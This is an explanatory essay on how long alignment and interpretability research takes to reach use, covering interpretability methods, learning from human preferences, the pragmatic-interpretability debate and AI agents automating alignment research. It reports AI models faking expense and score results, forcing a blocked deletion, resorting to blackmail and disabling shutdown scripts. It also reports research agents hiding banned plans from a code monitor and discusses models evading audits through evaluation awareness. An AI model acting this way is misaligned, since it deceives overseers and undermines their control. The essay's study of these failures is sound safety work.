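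Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows what the decoded text adds. While checking expenses in one test, the model found a receipt that broke several overlapping rules. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the decoded text included "maybe the grader is lenient", though nobody had mentioned a grader. The model's final answer counted the receipt twice, with no note. In another test, just before the model forced through a deletion that a policy had blocked, the decoded text mentioned approval that the user had never given.

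A reader of the written reasoning would miss motives like these. But Anthropic ran the method on transcripts that its behavioural monitors had already flagged, most of them from a version of the model earlier than the released one. The results therefore don't show how often the method would find a fault that the monitors had missed.

### Circuit analysis

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one behaviour. In November 2022 Wang and colleagues published the best-known early example in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies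 the remaining name, "Mary".

The full circuit uses 26 heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,600 channels, just to choose between two names. It also leaves out the network's other main type of layer.

Three years later, OpenAI's researchers explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They did this by training new models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each part connects to few others. To check a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with its average value over ordinary pretraining text and confirmed the behaviour survived. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, whose author worked on this, a person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

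The simpler models are new ones built to be readable, and nobody has yet made an existing model readable in the same way, which is a large limitation. The author thinks the method could be extended to existing models. The author's next goal is a fully interpretable GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, but the author concedes that sparse circuits cannot themselves scale to frontier models. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers can devise.

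Anthropic gave up some of this rigour to work at a larger scale, tracing how features affect one another inside a commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a "Texas" feature as an intermediate step to "Austin". In April 2025 Amodei wrote that his company had found only a small number of such circuits, by hand, and that he expected there to be millions. Ten months later, and 39 months after the 2022 circuit, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed attribution graphs, the diagrams produced by this less rigorous tracing, among the interpretability methods the company had experimented with in its alignment assessment.

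### Learning from human preferences

Some of the delay in turning research into products has causes outside the research. In June 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score R, with the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B set to e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The robot was then trained to maximize these scores. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without anyone having written a reward for it.

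Reinforcement learning from human feedback worked in its first paper, in 2017, but did not reach a product until January 2022, when OpenAI made InstructGPT the default language model in its paid service. ChatGPT followed that November. Before releasing InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers moved the method from simulated robots to text, tested it on summaries, and hired and trained about 40 people to write and rank answers. They also needed a language model capable enough to be worth training this way, and GPT-3 did not appear until June 2020, 19 months before InstructGPT.

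A new technique in 2026 would not face that last delay, since capable models already exist, so it would probably take less than the 4.6 years this method took. This method is also the most successful case by far, and it still did not solve the alignment problem.

### The global workspace result

In July 2026 Anthropic published a basic result that was almost usable as a tool from the start. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word that the model could say but often does not. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain broadcasts a few items at a time to many specialised systems.

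They found the patterns with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ of the network, they measured how a small change in the activation h at one position would change the final layer at that position and every later one, then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. In symbols, J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where t′ is at or after t. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the step the model uses to turn its final layer into word scores. This produces a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

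Anthropic's shorter account, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes tests of whether these patterns affect the model's output. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" partway through the network. When the researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. When they deleted the most active patterns throughout, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero.

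This matters for audits because a plan to deceive people probably needs several steps of reasoning and so may have to pass through the part of the network that the lens can read. A bad habit that needs no reasoning might not pass through it. Anthropic found that the patterns account for less than a tenth of the network's internal activity.

The researchers tried the lens on several alignment problems:

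- In the blackmail test, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5's readout before it had written anything. With these patterns switched off, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail, which it had never done otherwise.
- A model organism trained to sabotage code showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of ordinary coding answers. An unmodified model showed nothing of the kind.
- In a scenario from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model edited a score file to fake an improvement, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values.

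The result also suggested a way to reduce dishonest behaviour through training. The researchers trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, never on the task itself, and it behaved dishonestly less often. Removing the patterns that this training had added largely undid the improvement, which is good evidence that the patterns caused it.

Anthropic released code with the paper, and Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, replicated some of the findings on an open model. A company could probably run the lens on a new model within days, so in that sense it would be ready to use. But it has no established error rate, and an auditor cannot tell from three or four striking cases how often "fraud" appears in a harmless model or how often the lens shows nothing in a dangerous one. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond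 to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

There is little sign so far that anyone has used the lens to decide on a release. The Opus 4.6 scenario came from a real audit, but Anthropic does not claim that its auditors had the lens at the time. The Opus 5 card came out 18 days after the paper, and its section on model internals relies on the natural language autoencoder and does not mention the lens.

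### Lead times side by side

The table counts from the first published result to the first known use on a model near release. Open cases run to November 2026.

| Line of work | First result | First known use | Years | What people had to build, or still lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | January 2022, InstructGPT | 4.6 | Capable language models, reward models for text, trained raters |
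| Circuit analysis | November 2022 | February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 3.3 | Feature dictionaries and a way to trace links between features |
| Sparse autoencoders | October 2023 | September 2025, Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9 | Training at scale, automatic labels, steering |
| Natural language autoencoders | 2026 | February 2026, Opus 4.6 | About 0 | An AI investigator to read the output |
| Jacobian lens | July 2026 | None known | 0.3 so far | Error rates |
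| Sparse circuits | November 2025 | None known | 1 so far | A way to apply them to existing models |
| Presumption of independence | November 2022 | None known | 4 so far | Estimates that work on large networks |
| Corrigibility | January 2015 | None known | 11.8 so far | A design that meets the requirements, then a way to train it |
| Singular learning theory | 2009 | None known | 17 so far | Predictions about goals in large networks |

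The four lines that reached use took 2.4 years on average. That figure is badly biased because it leaves out the five lines that haven't reached use. Dividing the total years for all nine lines by the four successes gives a rough correction of about 11 years, or 6.7 without singular learning theory, which began as statistics and not as a safety project. This method assumes that every line has the same constant chance of success each year. These numbers also depend heavily on which lines are in the table. It omits lines that people tried and abandoned without a well-known paper, and including them would raise the average.

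The starting dates are also debatable. The lag for natural language autoencoders is zero because Anthropic used the method before publishing it, but that figure leaves out the time its researchers spent developing it. The lag for sparse autoencoders would be 11 years if counted from the 2014 work on image networks. The successful lines of research also probably had far more people and computing power than the theory of agents ever did, so funding explains some of the difference.

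Even so, all four successes gave researchers something to test on existing models within a year or two and were in use within five. Of the theoretical lines of research, the Alignment Research Center's has come closest to that kind of test, though only on very small networks. In January 2026 the center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that had not yet been fully explained. Frontier models are many millions of times larger.

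### Amodei's 2025 forecast

In April 2025 Amodei predicted that interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He said he would bet strongly on this happening within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He also said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

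Use of interpretability tools has grown quickly since then. The best example he could offer in 2025 was a hidden-goal game in which some of the successful teams used them. By summer 2026, Anthropic was running these tools on many transcripts from new models and publishing the results.

The reliability of these tools has lagged behind. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, tools that read or change activations helped against the easiest models but not against those with the stricter concealment training. The tests did not include the newest methods, which might do better. Nobody has published a figure for how reliably such tools find faults that arise naturally. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists as a limit of its assessment that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find than the company expects. In November, Help Net Security reported that interpretability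 was one of four kinds of evidence Anthropic draws on, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing.

Given this record, the 2027 goal looks unlikely if it means the start of the year and doubtful if it means the end. The longer forecast could still prove right, and the speed at which new tools have reached audits is some evidence for it.

Amodei worried that the MRI might come too late. He thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, three to nine years before his dates for the MRI. He argued that export controls on chips could give the United States and its allies a one- or two-year lead over China, part of which they could use for interpretability. By his own dates, even the whole lead would not close the gap.

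## What is the case for and against favouring ready tools?

If basic science may not be ready in time, researchers could move to work that could be useful sooner. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his interpretability team at Google DeepMind urged their field to do roughly that. The debate that followed was mostly about interpretability, but much of it applies to any choice between quick results and deeper understanding.

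### DeepMind's proposal

A Google DeepMind team used to aim at reverse-engineering networks completely, but the results were disappointing. It now recommends working backwards from a problem. Researchers pick a goal that matters for future AI, such as stopping models from acting differently when they are being tested, then choose a proxy task for that goal and judge each method by how well it does on the task.

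They also try the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that the computer would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. When they told it that shutting down took priority over everything else, it always complied. This answered their question, so they did not examine the model's internals.

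The team limits the time for open-ended exploration, to about two weeks in its own projects. By then researchers should be able to use their findings to do something or to predict the result of an experiment. If they can't, they try another approach or another project. One project that DeepMind supervised began as a loose comparison between a model trained to reason at length and the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The researchers guessed that the base model could already do this, but not at the right times. They had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to choose when to go back, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

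Other projects start from a task. In one, every training example contained a misleading cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the parts of the model's activations that represented the unwanted concept. This also worked against emergent misalignment, so a developer might be able to turn it into a fix for use in training.

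DeepMind wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives extra weight to work that pays off in two to five. It thinks advanced AI could plausibly arrive that soon, and that early arrivals are the most important cases to influence. They are also among the easiest to study, since today's models should resemble the dangerous ones more closely if those come soon. Even if advanced AI were 20 years away, DeepMind would want frequent feedback, because it expects long-term progress to break down into shorter steps.

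DeepMind calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want it to stop, but argues that the next researcher deciding what to work on would probably do more good elsewhere.

The proposal also does not recommend finishing tools that companies could use now. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, Nanda denied that his team had switched to applied work. The team uses proxy tasks mostly to learn which methods might work on later models. Most of this research therefore has an intermediate lead time. A result in three years would be quick for agent foundations, but it would not help if the dangerous system arrived next spring. Someone who takes the no-warning scenario seriously has reason to want some work that would be usable sooner than DeepMind's.

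### The case for full understanding

Four days later, Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, published a defence of full reverse-engineering. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to it. If they know why a method works, it is more likely to keep working on a new kind of system, or at least to give them some warning before it fails. Gao compares the alternative to fixing software by switching vaguely relevant settings until the problem goes away, without knowing what would break the program again. He thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that people are just hoping they last long enough.

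DeepMind's shutdown experiment gives this some support, because an explanation that was good enough for Gemini did not fully carry over to another company's models. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in coding, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The models are closed, so DeepMind could not investigate and could only guess that coding models tend to seek out anything that resembles a coding puzzle.

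Inoculation prompting shows how explaining why a method works can reveal a weakness. If the method works because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, the behaviour might return when a later prompt resembles the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found the behaviour under such prompts. But this explanation is only a rough sketch of what happens in training, so the example supports having some explanation more than having the complete one Gao wants.

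Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. To test whether they understand a feature, researchers can write down when they think it activates, replace the real activations with the ones their explanation predicts, and see whether the model performs as well as before. To test a circuit, they can scramble everything they think is irrelevant to it and check that the behaviour survives. Since every current method fails the strictest measures, researchers use weaker ones and tighten them over time. Gao concedes that few people want to write papers about circuits that pass stricter tests, because these look no more impressive than older circuits that passed looser ones.

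Researchers could use these measures to tell whether they are getting closer to a full explanation, but not whether a partial one would help anyone catch a dangerous model. That is why DeepMind, after its experience with sparse autoencoders, wants to judge reverse-engineering by what people can do with it.

The commenter who thought networks too detailed to understand fully called Gao's goal "unattainable". The commenter used to be more hopeful about settling for good arguments instead of complete ones, but networks make that hard in practice. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment understates what the missing part did. Some attention heads also push against the answer that other heads support. And if ambitious researchers accept partial answers, it is unclear how they still differ from the pragmatic ones. The commenter nevertheless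 wants ambitious work to continue, partly because its results seem more likely to apply to very different systems.

Nanda's team makes a similar case in its own post. It thinks networks contain some readable structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Nearly all the successes so far have come from the readable part. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, summarised the remaining hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques. If the gaps were random, that would catch a given dangerous thought about 81% of the time, but a deceptive model might keep such thoughts in the gaps.

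*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes the claim that networks are too complicated to explain. It points out that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on explaining. The comparison helps Gao less than it might seem to, because doctors have long had useful medicines even though nobody yet has a complete account of a cell.

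### Can anyone plan a breakthrough?

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answered DeepMind with the history of the telescope. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, in Venice, were selling spectacles, which let people with poor sight keep working. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker tried to patent a tube of lenses for seeing distant things. Galileo heard about it in June 1609, built his own within days and soon raised the magnification from threefold to twentyfold. The Venetian senate doubled his salary because the telescope could show ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see, and found moons around Jupiter.

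A reader objected that this made Galileo sound idle, when he had long been working on the deepest scientific questions of his time and hoped the sky would help answer them. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, agreed and rewrote a paragraph to add background going back sixty years to Copernicus. The corrected version supports DeepMind's case better, because Galileo had a specific question, a tool others had developed for practical reasons, and a quick way to get an answer. But nobody looking for practical results sixty years earlier would have funded the work that led to the question.

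Richard Ngo, who works on a theory of agency, made the point more strongly in a comment on DeepMind's post. He argued that planning for impact steers people away from important science, because it is almost impossible to know in advance what a breakthrough will be useful for. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

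DeepMind had already partly conceded this. It accepts that short time limits may make it miss some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much that matters. It thinks some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do because they find that work most appealing. The team is guessing how researchers spend their time, and admits that it finds the numbers hard to judge.

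DeepMind's leading example of useful work also doesn't quite follow its method. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, started by wondering what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. A related project spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chat model's "Assistant" character is. Its researchers found a promising direction in the activations before they turned to concrete tests, such as whether the direction could make the model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind thinks starting with a proxy task might have led that project nowhere. It attributes the success of Lindsey's team to good judgement and to early access to new models, which makes the team likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. Most researchers don't have that access, but investigators facing a new and dangerous model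 would, so some practice at open-ended exploration may help prepare them.

Another commenter replied to Ngo that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that created the danger, and was reluctant to encourage more of it even among safety researchers. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field set that aim aside when it began pursuing higher scores with ever larger networks. He didn't expect this answer to fully satisfy the commenter.

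### Does incremental work reduce the risk?

Ngo's wider complaint was that much of AI safety had become "marginalist" and no longer aimed to solve the problem. He later regretted the word because it combined two complaints. Some people had stopped trying to make models more aligned and were mostly producing evidence to persuade politicians. Others were still trying, but as engineers do, by improving whatever seemed to work. He wanted more science, meaning work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and he wanted people to know the work had succeeded before they had to depend on it.

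Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety team and was the lead author of its 2025 safety plan, defended the engineers. He argued that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks such work could be enough should generally favour it. He listed several methods that could prevent a catastrophe, including chain-of-thought monitoring and AI control, which limits the harm an untrusted model can do. He also noted that Ngo's term "engineering" covered much of what most people call science.

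Shah conceded that people might not know in advance whether these methods had solved the problem. This matters more in the no-warning scenario, where nobody could learn from a first failure. Ngo reasonably wants to know beforehand, but so far no line of foundational research has produced that kind of knowledge for a frontier model either.

Ngo also doubted that incremental work is reliably good. He was unsure whether most of the field's work, apart from agent foundations and interpretability, helped, hurt or had no effect. His examples included evaluations, almost all policy work and learning from human feedback, which helped turn language models into popular products. He accepted that engineering might reduce the risk, but thought this would require luck. Shah replied that almost any community in AI safety has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he still expected the work as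 a whole to reduce the risk substantially.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position* that the same work could look good or bad depending on which danger a researcher worries about. Training a model to make up fewer facts is an improvement if the worry is harm from incompetent AI, but it might also make a capable system with the wrong goals better at getting round oversight. *Position* therefore calls on researchers to say which danger they have in mind, and to distinguish the alignment they ultimately want from the proxies they measure.

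### How hard is alignment?

Shah thought the disagreement obviously depended on something like how hard alignment is, and he wished Ngo had said so. A series of partial improvements could be enough if alignment is moderately hard, but if it is extremely hard, they could all work as intended and still fall far short of what is needed.

He pictured success as an S-shaped (logistic) curve, where effort matters most in the middle. On such a curve, a given improvement always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The table below uses invented figures and assumes that a set of ready tools multiplies the odds by 1.5.

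| How hard alignment is | Chance of success without the tools | Chance with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 points |
| Moderate | 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 points |
| Hard | 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 points |
| Extremely hard | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 points |

The tools are worth about twenty times as much in the second row as in the last. Someone who thinks the last row describes the world can accept every test result and still reasonably find the tools uninteresting.

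Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. This surprised Shah, because engineering should be useful in that part of the curve. Shah could think of a few ways to reconcile this estimate with doubts about engineering. One is to believe that alignment is either nearly guaranteed or nearly hopeless, without knowing which. If there is a 70% chance of a world where success is 99% likely and a 30% chance of one where it is 1% likely, the overall chance of success is about 70%. The tools in the table would then add only 0.4 percentage points. If alignment were a single, moderately difficult problem with the same 70% chance of success, they would add almost 8.

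Another way is to think that people can hardly tell which changes are improvements. This seems closest to what Ngo said about luck. So people who agree on how hard alignment is could still disagree about ready tools if they disagree about how well anyone can recognise progress.

The evidence doesn't settle how hard alignment is. Developers have reduced many faults in current models without removing them. That is consistent with a moderately hard problem, but also with one whose hard part starts only when a model can hide its faults well.

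### If nothing available would help

*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues that researchers who see no way to reduce near-term risk should do foundational work, recruit people and build up the field, however short their timelines. If they are convinced that AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe soon and that no approach can make this less likely in the time available, near-term work is useless by assumption. Long-term work probably won't be finished in time either, but it could still help if the catastrophe comes later than expected.

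The essay's author does not hold this view and thinks people should fund a range of projects because some may pay off soon. The reasoning is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the second belief.

Let s be the chance that dangerous AI arrives before the basic science is ready. Let a be how much a given amount of work on ready tools reduces the risk in that case, and b how much the same amount of work on basic science reduces it if there is time to finish. Ready tools are the better choice when s·a is greater than (1 − s)·b, which is the same as a being greater than b(1 − s)/s. If a is exactly zero, basic science wins for any s below 100%, which is the argument's conclusion. If a is above zero, the choice depends heavily on s. The table assumes that b is 1 percentage point.

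| Chance that danger arrives before the science is ready | Effect at which ready tools become the better choice |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3 points |
| 50% | 1 point |
| 75% | 0.33 points |
| 90% | 0.11 points |
| 99% | 0.01 points |

A researcher who is 90% sure that dangerous AI will arrive before basic science pays off should prefer the science only if ready tools would do less than a ninth as much good in that case as the science would do with enough time. This threshold falls as the researcher becomes surer of an early arrival. The calculation ignores any use the tools would have later, which would favour them further.

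The belief that nothing would help applies to today's tools and to anything people could finish before the danger arrives. A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone could justify such confidence, since people had done almost no work on near-term approaches, let alone tried many and seen them fail.

People have since tried more of these tools. Anti-scheming training made covert actions much rarer in tests, and OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm before the Hugging Face breach. But auditors missed most of the best-concealed planted faults, and several training fixes hid a fault without removing it. Given these results, the tools very likely have some effect on current models. Nobody has measured their effect on a system capable of severe harm, though, which a pessimist can fairly say is the only case that matters.

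But the effect doesn't have to be large. In the earlier example of a clean audit, 20 of every 100 models had a serious fault. The single AI agent that won the hidden-goal game 13% of the time would catch 2.6 of those 20. If the company prevented harm in only one in ten of those cases, the risk would fall by 0.26 percentage points, more than twice the threshold in the 90% row.

That figure is for having an audit at all. For a researcher choosing a project, the relevant measure is its counterfactual value, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Companies already run audits, so one more person's work on them would add much less than 0.26 points. One more person's basic science would also add much less than a full point, and many lines of basic research have produced nothing that developers use. The comparison depends on the ratio between these two contributions.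 Nobody knows that ratio, but it would have to be extremely lopsided for the argument to hold.

Anyone who doubts that ready tools will work may also have to be more pessimistic about the science. If alignment is so hard that every available method fails, the theory that solves it is probably harder to find, so b would be smaller too.

Research isn't the only option. A commenter on DeepMind's post objected to the argument that people must do what they can in the time left because timelines are now too short for the real work. The commenter would rather secure more time, and encouraged researchers to consider moving into policy or activism. If no research could help soon, delaying the danger would be worth more than work on either ready tools or foundational science.

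### False reassurance

A tool can do well on tests and still cause harm if people trust it too much. Nanda said in his talk that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in Anthropic's scenarios, the company seemed to have "magically solved alignment". If Anthropic had not checked for evaluation awareness, the result would have made it overconfident.

DeepMind gives a similar example. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", could score very well and still miss any deliberate deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports DeepMind's approach, describes this as a risk throughout the approach, because the harder researchers optimise for a proxy, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal it stands for.

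More capable models could make the problem worse. A commenter on Gao's essay argued that many pragmatic methods find a warning signal and then optimise against it, which encourages models to hide the signal. Another added that, in the worst case, a model could encrypt its thoughts and pass every test until it was too late. A third, commenting on DeepMind's post, expected that forcing the first words of a model's reply, a useful auditing trick, would stop working as models learn to look out for it. If so, the trick's success rate against the 56 faulty models overstates how well it would work on the models that matter most.

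Looking inside the model doesn't remove the problem. In the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that researchers who judge their work by whether a safety score improves will gradually stop asking whether they have understood anything. The post's main example is the natural language autoencoder, which puts a model's activations into words. Yogesh quotes a warning from Anthropic's own paper on the method that the text could describe something the activation doesn't contain. Nobody can trace which part of the activation produced which part of the text, so a made-up description could alarm or reassure an auditor.

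How much harm this does depends on what people do after a clean result. If a company keeps the same 100 models, 20 of them faulty, under restrictions that prevent harm from half the faulty ones, then 10 models cause harm without an audit. An audit that catches a quarter of the faulty models finds 5, which we can assume the company deals with safely, and misses 15. If the company then lifts the restrictions on the models that pass, all 15 cause harm, which is worse than having no audit. If it keeps the restrictions, only 7.5 do. With these figures, an audit has to catch more than half of the faults before lifting the restrictions does less harm than having no audit.

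The usual reply is that nobody should rely on one tool. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* describes several imperfect checks, including traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions and questioning many copies of a model that can't coordinate their answers. Evidence from the model's internals can support or contradict the results. The post argues that this combination would be more robust than internal or external checks alone, though not guaranteed to work. DeepMind adds that researchers should keep looking for ways their own proxy tasks could mislead them. It also no longer believes that methods which look inside a model are inherently more rigorous, so switching to foundational research wouldn't avoid misplaced confidence.

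The reply holds as long as the checks fail for different reasons, but evaluation awareness might make them all fail together. A model that can tell when people are testing it could behave well in the audit and ignore the trap, and its copies could all give the same harmless answer without coordinating.

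## Which alignment research can AI already do?

The counterfactual value of a project depends on whether someone else would do it, and AI might soon be able to. Suppose a team spends this year building a better test for flattery, and next year AI systems could build the same test in a weekend. If there is an automation window before dangerous AI arrives, the team has gained little more than a year's use of the test, but without one, nobody else would have built it in time. Many ready-to-use techniques are like this test, because AI can improve work by trial and error when people can score it quickly.

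### Ten failures with known tests

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents did this kind of work from start to finish. The same study produced the quick fix for an early Claude Opus 4.8, but most of it concerned much smaller models. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals), deception and power seeking. For each one they picked an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that still had plenty of room to improve.

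Each run began with four agents writing a survey of published methods. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor read the code before training and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and every agent could see the others' scores and code.

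Methods were judged by the share of the possible improvement they achieved on each benchmark. If a model scores b before training and s afterwards, the share is (s − b) / (1 − b), so a model that goes from 60% to 90% has achieved 75% of the possible improvement. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Shares of 60%, 60% and 5% average 42%, but their geometric mean is 26%.

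According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all of the simulated conversations run by the auditing program Petri.

### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to compete with the agents. The participants had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to write down a training method, which the study's staff then ran. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found better methods for all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

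The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea and had no chance to improve it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed a check on the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours.

Anthropic's most striking comparison is on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would put that human method between 62% and 71%, depending on how the company calculated the improvement. The two methods shared a core mechanism, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure.

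Giving agents a researcher's starting idea made no difference across 30 runs. They tended to settle on approaches already common in the literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used one published technique. In single runs without internet access, agents with a prepared literature survey closed 29.4% of the sycophancy gap and agents without one closed 20.7%, but results varied enough between runs that this is only suggestive evidence that agents relied on the literature.

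The agents borrowed some of their methods from research into how models represent ideas. For jailbreaks, they combined safety training with edits to a direction in the model's activations that controls refusal, which interpretability researchers had described in 2024. About three quarters of the sycophancy methods steered activations, usually to make the model produce cleaner examples for its own training. When Chen and colleagues limited the agents to two simpler kinds of training, the best result fell from 26.4% to 18.7%, which they attributed mainly to the lack of steering. If agents can turn a published basic result into a training fix in two days, a window would considerably shorten the lead time of some foundational work, provided someone had already done the basic research.

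### What the scores leave out

The researchers first called the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized", which is fairer because the agents needed a benchmark for every fault. The benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and nobody tested whether the gains persist after later training. The 28 participants may not represent the strongest researchers, who work at frontier companies with more time and resources.

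The check on general abilities was weak too. It covered only school-level maths, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, and a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to fail it, as Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop could be noise on its own, but a drop in all ten is hard to attribute to chance. This casts doubt on the claim in Anthropic's summary that the fixes improve safety "without degrading capabilities".

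In an emergency, the most important limit is probably the number of benchmarks. When a team of agents had only one test for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), it closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two tests it had not seen, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning it made the model worse on the second. A newly discovered fault would have one test at most. Much of the human work also comes before the agents start. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each benchmark they considered before accepting it.

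The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by luck. In a few, an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI that approved its code. The monitors caught them partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing. Chen and colleagues warn that a researcher model more intent on its score might tamper with the scoring or choose its runs selectively.

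Progress may also slow as the faults get harder. The study worked because each attempt took half an hour. Some faults may appear only when an agent has been working for days. If one attempt took five days, five agents would need 150 days for 150 attempts, unless the company could afford to run many more agents at once. Capabilities research gets quicker feedback, so it could advance faster than alignment research even while alignment research kept improving.

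### Research without a score

Carlsmith divides research by how people judge the results. In what he calls number-go-up research, they check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether a result fits the data and what new predictions it makes. He counts mathematics as normal science because people have good ways of checking proofs. In conceptual research, as in philosophy, people can't rely mainly on experiments or proofs, so they have to judge results mostly by thinking about them.

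He counts much alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it. Conceptual work looks harder to automate, since people have a poor record of agreeing on it. Foundational research includes both kinds of work. An AI could prove that a certain agent design never interferes with its off switch, and people could check the proof. They would still have to judge whether the theorem describes the property they want in a real system, which is a conceptual question.

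AI can do more alignment research when someone invents a way to measure the results. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Claude agents looked for ways to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The agents could search for better methods because they could score each one by the strong model's performance.

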